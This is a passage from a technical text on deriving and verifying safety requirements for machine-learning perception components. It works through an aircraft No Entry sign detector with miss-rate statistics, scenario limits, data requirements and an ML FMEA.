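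The answer depends on the confirmation threshold. Solving the formula for three thresholds gives these limits:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that block the alert | Highest miss rate per image that meets the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.172 |

For the first and last rows, Pai reads slightly higher values from a graph, 0.087 and 0.177. The differences are too small to affect the choice of six.

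Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution with little justification, although they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Under the binomial formula, their choice gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign. That is twice the objective and matches the allocation before it was halved to account for the two signs per flight.

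### From a miss rate to a test

Pai writes ten requirements, several of which express one limit twice, once in terms of hits and once in terms of misses. Without the duplicates, they are:

| What the requirement covers | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole learned component | Probability of missing a sign | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Confirmation step | Detections needed in a window of twelve | At least 6 |
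| Network | Probability of a miss per image | At most 0.1 |
| Network | Share of missed images in a window | At most 0.187 |
| Network | Generalisation error | At most 0.124 |
| Network, in testing | Recall | At least 0.9 |

Recall is the share of images containing a sign in which the network detects the sign, so a recall of 0.9 means a miss rate of 0.1. The generalisation error is the network's true error rate over all the images it could receive. Pai restricts the analysis to scenes that contain a sign, where the only possible error is a miss. The generalisation error therefore equals the true miss rate and must not exceed 0.124.

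The figure of 0.187 is less clear. It is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by the 12 images in a window, or (1.2 + 1.04) / 12. If the figure applies to each window, the network may miss at most two images in any window, but a network with a miss rate of 0.1 and independent misses would break that limit in about 11 per cent of windows. If it applies only to the average, it adds nothing, because the requirement of 0.1 is already stricter.

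Nobody can measure the true miss rate, because nobody can test every possible image. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, to find how large a sample must be for its miss rate to be close to the true one. For η independent samples, the inequality is:

Pr(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen small probability δ and solving for η gives:

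η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The gap between the required rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124 is 0.024. Pai uses half of it as the tolerance ε, 0.012, and sets δ at 10⁻³. The result is:

η ≥ 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images

A measured miss rate of 0.1 would then support the claim that the true rate is at most 0.112. At 0.112, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴, still only half the objective. Here, δ is the chance that an unlucky sample misleads the testers, not how often an aircraft misses a sign.

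Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it requires more data than most cases need. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the sample. For a miss rate near 0.1, the usual formula gives about 6,800 images. Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the sample.

The samples must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Testers could collect 26,393 images by filming about 2,200 approaches to signs and keeping twelve images of each, but the twelve from each approach would be nearly identical. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier sign detector whose data requirements call for images taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign. Even a large number of such images would provide little evidence about the braking system, which has to recognise signs from 66 to 85 metres away.

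Representativeness is hard to check because inputs can have so many dimensions. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, note that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432. Engineers can instead check a few stated parameters, such as the time of day or the image's brightness. This can reveal that a sample is unrepresentative, for example because it has the wrong mix of times of day, but passing the check does not prove that the sample is representative in other respects.

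### Targets chosen to suit the model

Engineers can also base a target on what a model can achieve. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues ran two different networks in parallel and added a monitor that suppresses the output when the networks disagree about the type of sign or its position in the image. They set the permitted disagreement about position by experiment, to keep the output available more than 95 per cent of the time. In Pai's scheme, a suppressed detection would count as a miss, so a monitor that suppressed 5 per cent of detections would alone use up half of the allowed miss rate.

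*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes failure-rate limits for models that estimate a quantity rather than detect an object. An output counts as a failure if its error exceeds a safety threshold. The permitted share of failures is 10 per cent for a minor failure condition, 5 per cent for major, 3 per cent for hazardous and 1 per cent for catastrophic. Each limit is reduced by a margin to account for the difference between test and operation.

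The limit for minor conditions happens to match Pai's, but Dalla Corte chose these values as ambitious yet reachable with current methods, and relies on monitors, fallbacks and human oversight to reduce the remaining risk. Aviation's acceptable probability falls by a factor of a million from minor to catastrophic conditions, while Dalla Corte's limit falls by a factor of ten. Such limits are useful to a developer who needs a target before the system's design is settled, but judging whether they are strict enough requires an analysis of the rest of the system, like Pai's fault tree.

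### When the images fail together

Pai's figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵ relies on the misses being independent, and Pai concedes that they are not. Successive images show the same scene a tenth of a second apart, and a fixed network treats similar images similarly. The data requirements for the 2023 sign detector list six factors: airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways offset. During one approach to a sign, only the distance is certain to change. The offset may hardly change, and the other four factors stay the same. If low sun hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide the sign in the next eleven.

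In the extreme case, the network either detects a sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve. With a miss rate of 0.1, it would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective, and the confirmation step would provide no benefit.

Much weaker dependence between misses is also enough to make the system fail the objective. In the table, the network misses the sign in every image of some encounters, and its misses in the remaining encounters are independent. The average miss rate is 0.1 in every row, so each network would have a recall of 0.9.

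| Encounters missed in every image | Miss rate per image in the rest | Signs the component misses | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.005% | One quarter |
| 0.01% | 9.99% | 0.015% | Three quarters |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 5 times |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1% | 50 times |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 500 times |

To meet the objective, the network must entirely miss fewer than about one encounter in 5,000. A measured recall of 0.9 gives almost no information about whether it does.

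A recall of 0.9 is neither sufficient nor necessary to meet the objective. The failure rate at this recall can be even higher than in the last row. A network that missed exactly seven images in each failed encounter and none in the others would fail in 17 per cent of encounters. A network that missed every second image would have a recall of only 0.5, but the confirmation step would find six detections in every window, so the component would never miss a sign.

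Designers could still derive a target that guarantees the objective for any pattern of misses. Each missed sign requires at least seven missed images out of twelve, so the share of missed signs can be at most 12/7 of the miss rate per image. For the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the miss rate per image must therefore be at most about 0.00012, more than 800 times stricter than Pai's target. A camera at 85 metres may not be able to achieve this, but the difference shows how much Pai's target depends on the independence assumption.

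Suppose the designers doubled the camera's rate to twenty images per second and required twelve detections out of 24. With a miss rate of 0.1, the binomial formula would give a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁸ of missing a sign, nearly 600 times lower than before. But the formula assumes that misses are independent, and the extra images would show the same sign in the same light, so it would probably overstate the improvement.

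The formula also assumes the same miss rate in all twelve images, which is unlikely because the sign appears about 29 per cent wider at 66 metres than at 85. This assumption is much less dangerous, because if the misses are independent and their rates average 0.1, unequal rates make seven or more misses less likely.

### Does it matter if the model only sets requirements?

Pai replies that the binomial model is only for setting the requirements. Engineers must not use it to verify that the component meets them. To do that, they must test the component on realistic, correlated sequences of images against all ten requirements, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the component as a whole.

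This answers part of the objection. If testers count missed encounters rather than missed images, a network that is blind to 1 per cent of encounters will miss about one sign in 100 and clearly fail. Engineers often use a simplified model to choose a first design and then test the real system.

Pai also makes the stronger claim that the requirements meet the objective by construction, but this is true only of the first requirement, which is the objective itself. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between the best case, a component that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong, so any component verified to perform at least as well as the requirements should meet the objective. This argument fails for the requirements on the network. All the networks in the last table have a miss rate of 0.1, yet three of the five break the objective, because a network's errors can be far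 more concentrated than random ones even when they are no more frequent.

The distinction matters when different companies build the network and the system. A supplier could deliver a network that meets the contract's recall target of 0.9, and the aircraft maker might discover only in the final tests that it misses fifty times as many signs as allowed. The recall target is still useful as an early check, because a network with independent misses and a recall of 0.8 could not meet the objective. But the supplier also needs a requirement about how the misses cluster. Pai's limit of 0.187 on the share of missed images in a window could become one if combined with a limit on how many windows may exceed it.

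### Limits for particular conditions

In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode, and warns that the error rates behind statistical bounds are averages. It suggests that developers find the parts of the operational design domain where errors are concentrated, and then change the architecture, restrict the system's use or use another remedy. If the required statistical margin is too large to be practical, developers can constrain the training further or redesign the system around the model.

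Dalla Corte turns this advice into a second set of limits. Before choosing a model, developers divide the operating conditions into groups, for example by time of day and visibility. They then identify the critical groups, such as those with the highest error rates. In these groups, the permitted share of failures is 1.5 times the overall limit, or 15 per cent for a minor condition. If the model exceeds this higher limit, developers must either exclude those operating conditions from the system's use or return to development.

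For the sign detector, a separate limit for low sun would reveal a network that fails in low sun, provided that low sun had been defined as a group. But a limit of 15 per cent would be too loose, because even if misses were independent, the probability of missing a sign would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the objective. Dalla Corte accepts worse performance in critical groups because the aircraft spends little time in them. That is reasonable for an average over all flights, but the average understates the risk for a crew that taxis into the sun every evening.

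Small groups also contain few test images, so their measured error rates are uncertain. Dalla Corte leaves the statistical margin out of the limits for groups, partly because collecting enough extra images to shrink it could make the whole dataset unrepresentative. Developers could avoid this by testing rare conditions on a separate dataset and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs.

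### What the calculation leaves out

Pai assumes that the camera works, that preprocessing does not distort the images, and that no data are corrupted on the way to the crew. Pai also assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign, which removes false alarms from the calculation. The whole allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ therefore goes to missed signs, although false alarms are also malfunctions of the learned component. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

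False alerts would also affect the choice of threshold. Suppose the network reports a sign in 5 per cent of images that contain none, and these errors are independent. An hour of taxiing contains about 3,000 separate windows of twelve images. With a threshold of six, the crew would get a false alert about once every 30 hours of taxiing, and with a threshold of five, about once every two hours. A lower threshold allows a weaker network to meet the objective for missed signs but gives the crew more false alerts.

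False alarms can cluster too. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft detector that misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed a helicopter whose rotor sits on a part shaped much like a cone. If the braking system's network misclassifies a cone as a sign in one image, it will probably do so in all twelve, in which case the confirmation step would accept the false alarm.

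The calculation also leaves out robustness, meaning how well the network performs on abnormal images (such as noisy or distorted ones). Pai proposes treating the permitted error of 0.124 as a total and reserving part of it for abnormal images. Reserving 0.04, for example, would leave 0.084 for ordinary images.

Drift, a gradual change in operating conditions, is another difficulty. If signs fade and the miss rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the binomial formula puts the probability of missing a sign at 3.9 × 10⁻³, nearly eighty times the earlier value and about twenty times the objective. Pai's answer is to describe the operational design domain carefully and state how long the mix of conditions should remain stable.

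Finally, the method covers only a network that gives a yes-or-no answer about one kind of sign. A network that distinguishes several signs can also mistake one for another, and a network that estimates a distance can be wrong by any amount. Pai plans to extend the method to these cases, possibly with a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image, and with Bayesian methods to represent uncertainty about the rates.

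### Can software have a failure probability?

Some engineers would reject the calculation at its first step because they do not accept that software has a failure probability. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) observe that the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical predictions of software failure, whereas DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, rejects them. They agree with DO-178C, arguing that the statistical techniques rest on unwarranted assumptions about software and produce overly optimistic failure rates, and that developers should use other evidence to show that software is safe before it enters service.

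Daniels and Tudor's paper drew several replies, including a letter from Littlewood and Strigini, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that Daniels and Tudor's examples violate the conditions for the model they criticise. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same probability of success. Pai makes the same assumption about the twelve images. An example that breaks these conditions shows that someone has misapplied the model, but not that the model is unsuitable for all software.

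In Pai's definition of a failure probability, only the inputs are random. The definition would also apply to ordinary software, because a program with a bug fails on a fixed set of inputs too.

When engineers find a bug in ordinary software, they can usually correct it, so a measured failure rate is soon out of date. Developers of a sign detector expect it to miss some images however long they train it, and must design the rest of the system around those misses. The case for a numerical target is therefore stronger for a learned component than for ordinary software, even if one accepts Daniels and Tudor's view of the latter.

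Regulators have not settled on a method for deriving these targets. EASA asks for failure probabilities where the safety assessment is quantitative, but acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA has set objectives for describing a learned component's operating conditions, but no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

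In a mailing-list discussion of the dispute, Ladkin called the warning against misusing statistics apt and added that many of the published techniques have prerequisites that are difficult to assure in practice. For the sign detector, the prerequisite of independence between images plainly fails. Independence between encounters is easier to defend but not guaranteed, since an airline whose home airport has one badly faded sign would meet the same blind spot on every flight.

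## Writing requirements when behaviour cannot be fully specified

Nobody can write a rule for every image a sign detector might receive, so engineers write exact rules where they can and cover the rest with conditions, examples and permitted error rates. They can test an error rate, such as no more than one missed sign in 5,000, but developers need more than that to build the detector. They also need to know which signs count, from what distance and in what light, and what the detector should do with an image it can't interpret.

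### What engineers can state exactly

Exact rules cover a good deal, because much of a learned component is ordinary software. For the sign detector, engineers might require it to:

- deliver a result within 100 milliseconds of each image;
- give only the results "sign", "no sign" and "unavailable";
- confirm a sign when at least six of the last twelve results are "sign";
- never report "no sign" when the camera has sent no valid image.

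Engineers can check all four without defining what a sign looks like. They can also filter out some false alarms with partial rules, like the height limit for pedestrians. A fixed sign takes up more of the image as the aircraft approaches, so software could reject a series of detections in which the sign gets smaller.

### From a safe function to a measurable model

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method developed at the University of York. In the first stage, engineers give the learned component a safety requirement that does not mention machine learning. For instance, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. A conventional backup or a human check can reduce what the component has to do.

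In the second stage, engineers turn this into quantities they can measure on a model. Performance requirements might be that the model locates a pedestrian to within 5 pixels and detects people with at least 0.93 accuracy. Robustness requirements might be that it does so in all expected lighting conditions and for any pose.

Performance measures have to reflect harm. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, but accuracy counts each as one error. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that a detector can recognise a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place. A car on a motorway might then stop for a sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit.

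Engineers validate the requirements through expert review, or by simulating a system that meets them and checking whether it is safe. Simulation is most useful if the simulated component makes as many errors as the requirements allow, in the worst pattern they allow. In the braking system, such a simulation would have shown that a recall of 0.9 permits far too many missed signs when the misses cluster.

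Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to controllers that learn from rewards. The paper uses a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding, running out of energy or staying too long in unsafe zones.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found large gaps, including in AMLAS, which Hawkins co-wrote. AMLAS covers what developers must demonstrate but gives no detailed method for writing the requirements or judging whether they are good enough. The survey also found no agreed definition of robustness and few practical ways to trace a requirement to a model that developers keep retraining. Many researchers call for "sufficient" or "consistent" data,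 but the survey found only one framework that provides a reference for judging this.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to close part of the gap with a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway. Their template for a component requirement includes the context, the metric and its limit, the number of consecutive images, the permitted failure probability and the confidence needed. They derived requirements at several levels, including these:

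| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | Keep the car within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Do not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, and precision (the share of reported lane markings that are real) above 0.995 |

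The perception requirement limits how long errors may persist, which a recall target alone does not. The model's accuracy requirement is less well justified. The researchers' calculation for persistent errors gave a required accuracy of 0.973, but they settled on 0.889 because of other safeguards in the system and the results of offline tests. This allows the model to be wrong on 11.1 per cent of images instead of 2.7 per cent. A reviewer can at least see where the researchers relied on judgement instead of calculation. The safeguards may justify the lower figure, but the researchers do not show how much each contributes.

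### Cataloguing scenarios and variation

The National Academies recommend scenario-driven development, in which engineers divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as a car turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, they specify how well each learned component must perform and what data it needs.

Engineers also have to name the dimensions along which inputs vary, such as light, distance and dirt. They can use CV-HAZOP, a checklist that applies HAZOP guide words to every step in computer vision, from the light source to the algorithm. For their image recognition study *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues kept 954 of the checklist's 1,470 entries. They dropped those that a change to a single image can't represent, including every entry about time. Designers of the sign detector would need to restore the entries about time,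 because the detector relies on twelve successive images.

Four kinds of light, three distances, three degrees of obstruction and five levels of dirt make 180 combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest starting with one part of the domain, such as sunny weather, and adding others until the parts cover everything relevant to the model. Engineers can leave out attributes that don't affect the model, but must record the omission so that others can challenge it. This scheme makes robustness testable by defining it as meeting the same performance requirements in every part of the domain.

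### Error limits that hold however often a scenario occurs

Training normally minimises the average error over the examples, so a model that does well in common scenarios can still do badly in a rare one. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) objects that learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. He wants accuracy that does not depend on this distribution.

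If w_s is the share of encounters that fall in scenario s, and e_s is the error rate there, the overall error rate is:

E = Σ w_s · e_s

Suppose the braking system misses 1 sign in 10,000 in ordinary light and 1 in 500 in low sun. If low sun accounts for 5 per cent of encounters, the system misses about 1.95 signs in 10,000, which just meets the objective of 2 in 10,000. At an airport where low sun accounts for 30 per cent, it misses 6.7 in 10,000, more than three times the objective. If the system instead misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 in every scenario, it meets the objective whatever the mix of scenarios.

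The limits can also vary with severity. The National Academies recommend much lower error rates in scenarios where mistakes do more harm, and training methods that penalise those mistakes more heavily. However, they warn in their research agenda that a single model built to withstand every change in distribution may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. A detector trained to find signs in glare, for example, might accept weaker evidence of a sign and raise more false alerts in ordinary light.

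These limits protect against changes in how often scenarios occur, but not against changes within a scenario. "Low sun" might include sun 15 degrees to one side of the sign and sun directly behind it. If the second is much harder, the error rate for "low sun" still depends on how often each occurs. Narrower scenarios would help, but each needs its own data.

Dietterich also proposes checking how a model f behaves between neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂. For α between 0 and 1, the check finds the largest value of:

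|f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]|

A small value means that the model's output follows a nearly straight line between the two examples, without an unexpected jump. Dietterich acknowledges that the calculation may not scale. The check is also better suited to inputs such as speed and distance than to photographs, because the average of two photographs is a double exposure, which a camera would seldom record.

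### Specifying the data

Training examples serve as the specification of a learned component, so the National Academies want designers to state how much data each scenario needs and how the data must vary. Designers first collect a small amount of data, train a model, and plot its accuracy against the amount of data. They can then extend this learning curve to estimate how much more they need.

Suppose a detector trained on 500 approaches in low sun misses 20 per cent of images, and each doubling of the data reduces the miss rate by a fifth. Reaching 10 per cent would take about 4,300 approaches, and reaching 5 per cent about 37,000. At some point it becomes cheaper to handle the remaining errors elsewhere in the system, so designers have to set the accuracy target and the architecture together.

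AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties, which the table applies to the sign detector:

| Property | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The camera is at the same height as on the aircraft |
| Completeness | The data include every kind of light in the operating domain |
| Accuracy | Labellers follow one written rule for partly hidden signs |
| Balance | Signs in low sun make up a stated share of the data |

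Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6 per cent of the training data came from male patients. They also cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after the researchers changed only how they settled specialists' disagreements over labels. Even one person's labels can vary. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with only 81 per cent of their own earlier labels.

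### Calibration and novelty requirements

The National Academies also want each learned component to give a calibrated measure of its uncertainty. If a detector gives many images a 90 per cent probability of containing a sign, about 90 per cent of those images should contain one.

The detector's probabilities have to match observed frequencies within each scenario. Suppose that the detector gives a 90 per cent probability of a sign for 900 images in ordinary light, of which 846 contain one, and for 100 images in low sun, of which 54 do. Overall, 90 per cent of the images contain a sign, but in low sun little more than half do. A controller that relied on the 90 per cent figure in low sun would greatly overestimate the chance that a sign was present.

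Developers can also have the model give a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99 per cent. If the set contains both "sign" and "no sign", the detector can report "unavailable". Calibration needs relatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the system's inputs in service. Calibration therefore still depends on how often each situation occurs, and the National Academies suggest updating it during operation.

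Each learned component also needs a novelty detector. Specifying data for it is paradoxical, because engineers who collect unusual images will usually want to train the main model on them, and the images are then no longer novel.

As a practical compromise, engineers could keep some kinds of image, such as pictures of snow-covered signs, entirely out of training, then require the novelty detector to flag 95 per cent of them while rejecting no more than 1 per cent of ordinary images. The operating-domain detector needs examples of every way the system can leave that domain, such as darkness, fog or excessive speed.

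### Human vision as the yardstick

Hu and colleagues compare the model with people so that they do not have to define an object. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the model's.

They measured visual change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. About 2,000 online participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and altered brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. They then found the point at which people's performance fell significantly. For frost, this produced two requirements:

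- the model must be at least as accurate on images with a visual change of up to 0.84 as on the originals;
- with a change of up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers as consistently as it does when the change is barely visible.

Engineers can check the second requirement on images that nobody has labelled.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but the shortfalls ranged from large to tiny. Changes in contrast lowered one model's accuracy on low-resolution images by 8 percentage points. Random noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, by 0.45 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.61. The test is also very strict, because a model whose accuracy did not fall at all would pass only about one time in twenty. The failure of all 13 models is therefore weaker evidence against them than it first appears.

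Requirements of this kind also need an absolute limit, because a detector that missed half of all signs in clear conditions, and the same half in frost, would satisfy both requirements. The thresholds also apply only to one task and one kind of image, so setting them for airport signs would require a new experiment.

A more serious problem for the braking system is that a human benchmark sets no requirement for conditions in which people can't see the sign, yet these are among the conditions in which pilots most need a warning. The benchmark can serve as a minimum for a backup system, but not as the whole requirement.

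### An illustration with the No Entry sign

The following requirements are an illustration, with invented limits and quotas except where they repeat earlier figures.

The function must warn the crew in time for them to stop before the aircraft enters a restricted area. At speeds of up to 30 knots, the learned component must therefore report a No Entry sign before the aircraft is within 66 metres of it. In low sun, the designers limit the speed to 15 knots, so the component must report the sign before the aircraft is within 28 metres. An approach is one filmed encounter with a sign, with images throughout the stated range of distances.

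| Light | Part of the sign visible | Distance | Most signs missed | Training approaches | Test approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | Over 90% | 66–85 m | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Ordinary daylight | 50–90% | 66–85 m | 1 in 5,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Low sun near the sign | Over 90% | 28–85 m | 1 in 10,000 | 4,300 | 30,000 |
| Low sun near the sign | 50–90% | 28–85 m | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
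| Night | Over 90% | 66–85 m | 1 in 5,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Night | 50–90% | 66–85 m | 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Any | Under 50% | Any | Left to the airport map | None | None |

The limit is stricter in low sun because the pilots are a weaker backup then. The 4,300 figure comes from the learning-curve example. The designers would replace the other training quotas once they had learning curves for those scenarios. Each test quota is the number of independent approaches that would support the limit with 95 per cent confidence if the system missed no signs.

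The last row goes back to the architecture, because more data would not help a camera to find a hidden sign.

The tests add up to 120,000 approaches, eight times as many as a single overall limit of 1 in 5,000 would need. Adding a second level of dirt would double the number. Designers who can't run that many could simulate some of the approaches, merge scenarios, or rely more on the map and require less of the detector. It is better to discover that there are too many tests while writing the requirements than after training the network.

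### Revising requirements after failures

Some requirements become apparent only after a system fails. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a framework called REAL that uses failures found in testing to revise the requirements. It starts from a standard relation in requirements engineering:

D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions about the surroundings, D, are true and the system follows its specification, S, then it meets the requirements, R. When the system violates a requirement in a test, engineers first ask whether the situation was realistic and within the system's scope. If it was, they can change the system, make the requirement more precise, or state an assumption they had taken for granted.

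The researchers tried this in a driving simulator with a car that brakes for pedestrians. Its detector, a small version of the YOLOv5 network, was trained on a general collection of images. Detection was unreliable in 25 initial runs with varied pedestrians, clothing and locations. Further experiments changed one or two factors at a time, with 15 runs for most configurations and five per type of pedestrian in fog. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking. It occasionally failed with adults at short distances, in bright clothing and in fog.

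The researchers then compared several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger network | Detection score up from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distances |
| Train further on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog up from 0% to 100% |
| Train further on 50 examples of failures | Confidence up by less than 5%; failures with children and fog remained |
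| Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

They also revised the requirements to include limits on visibility, response time and confidence.

The gentle braking rule made the car much safer without any change to the network. However, the researchers do not report how often it caused unnecessary braking. Two collisions in 25 runs are also compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from about 1 to 26 per cent. The rule depends on calibration too, because a 30 per cent threshold means little if the network's confidence does not match how often it is right.

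The 1,000 examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator as the tests, so the shared graphics may explain part of the improvement. The paper attributes the larger network's late braking to its slower processing, but there was probably another cause, because the network needed only 1.6 milliseconds more per image. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 2 centimetres in that time.

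Bennaceur and colleagues did not compare REAL with another method or involve actual stakeholders. Their experiment shows how a failure can lead to a better requirement, but it does not show that REAL finds more problems than ordinary testing would.

### Can a list of scenarios be complete?

No list of scenarios covers everything that a system will meet in an open environment. A novelty detector doesn't solve this problem, because engineers can evaluate it only on novelties that somebody has already thought of. The National Academies suggest training the detector on increasing numbers of known novelties and extrapolating the resulting curve to estimate its error rate. But future novelties may not resemble the known ones, so the estimate may be wrong. Dietterich says that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

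One response is to use methods that make errors in the list of requirements less likely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends a HAZOP or similar analysis of every way the component could contribute to a hazard. A checklist of typical requirements can support this, but experts still have to judge whether it is sufficient. The National Academies propose that several teams write requirements independently and that close agreement be treated as a sign that the requirements are valid.

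The overlap between two teams' scenario lists can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed. If one team lists 40 scenarios, another lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists, they have found 60 in total. If the teams worked independently and every scenario was equally easy to find, there would be about 40 × 50 / 30, or 67, scenarios, which leaves about seven that neither team found. But engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low, especially when they had missed many scenarios.

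Another approach is to keep revising the list while the system is in service. The National Academies call for an "outer loop" in which operators detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. Dietterich would look for anomalies and near misses, including cases in which only someone else's action prevented an accident. For example, a car may record a safe distance from a pedestrian who had to jump out of its way.

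The braking system needs such a requirement because, if it misses a sign and the pilots stop in time, nobody may notice the mistake. Engineers could require it to record every time the crew stops before a restricted area on the map without an alert. These records would reveal many missed signs before one led to an accident.

Even with learning in service, some crew will be the first to meet each new situation. That may be acceptable for a backup whose failures are minor. In Paul and colleagues' runway system, incorrect steering could be catastrophic, so the first encounter could cause an accident. Such a system needs protection that works even in situations missing from the list, such as an independent check on the aircraft's position that does not use the camera.

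## Analysing the learned component from the bottom up

Requirements derived from hazards cover only the situations somebody thought of. Engineers can find other weaknesses by examining the learned component and how its developers built it. In this component-first analysis, they list what can go wrong, measure how often it does, and trace the effects up to the system.

### FMEA for a data and training pipeline

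An ordinary FMEA lists parts and their failures. This works poorly inside a neural network, because a single parameter has no function that an analyst could name. Manufacturers also use process FMEA, which covers the steps of making a product, such as tightening a bolt. *The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies process FMEA to machine learning. It divides development into eleven steps and lists typical failures and remedies for each. The table draws on these failures and adds invented examples for the sign detector.

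| Step | Typical failure | Example in the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | The request is incomplete | Nobody asks for images in low sun |
| Collect data | The data do not match the request | The "low sun" images all have the sun behind the camera |
| Ingest data | Sensor records are out of step | Images carry the wrong distance to the sign |
| Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | A dirty lens blurs a week of images |
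| Preprocess data | Scaling distorts the data | Shrinking the images erases distant signs |
| Train the model | The model overfits | The network memorises the training airports |
| Tune the model | The settings are poor | Developers tune the network only on daylight images |
| Analyse the model | Developers rely on one measure | A recall of 0.9 hides clustered misses |
| Deploy the model | Integration adds new failures | A busy onboard computer drops images |
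| Validate the model | The test data depend on the training data | Images from one approach appear in both sets |
| Analyse feedback | Drift goes unnoticed | Signs fade and nobody measures the effect |

For each failure, analysts record the causes, the effect on the system and the existing controls. They then give three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood of occurrence, and difficulty of detection. The product of the scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which helps developers decide what to fix first. A completed row might look like this, with invented scores:

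| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Request data |
| Failure mode | The training data contain too few signs in low sun |
| Cause | The request specifies time of day but not the sun's position |
| Effect on the system | The crew gets no alert when low sun is near the sign |
| Current control | Developers check overall recall on a mixed test set |
| Severity | 4 |
| Occurrence | 7 |
| Detection | 9 |
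| RPN | 4 × 7 × 9 = 252 |
| Action | Request images by sun angle, and test low sun separately |
| Owner | Data lead |

If the action reduced occurrence and detection to 3 each, the RPN would fall to 36. Severity would stay at 4, because a missed sign does the same harm however rare it is.

Developers can't work out the severity score by examining the network. The 4 in this row reflects the FHA, which rates a missing alert MINOR because the pilots are also looking for the sign. If the system had to brake without a pilot's help, the same gap in the data might score 9 for severity, which would raise the RPN to 567.

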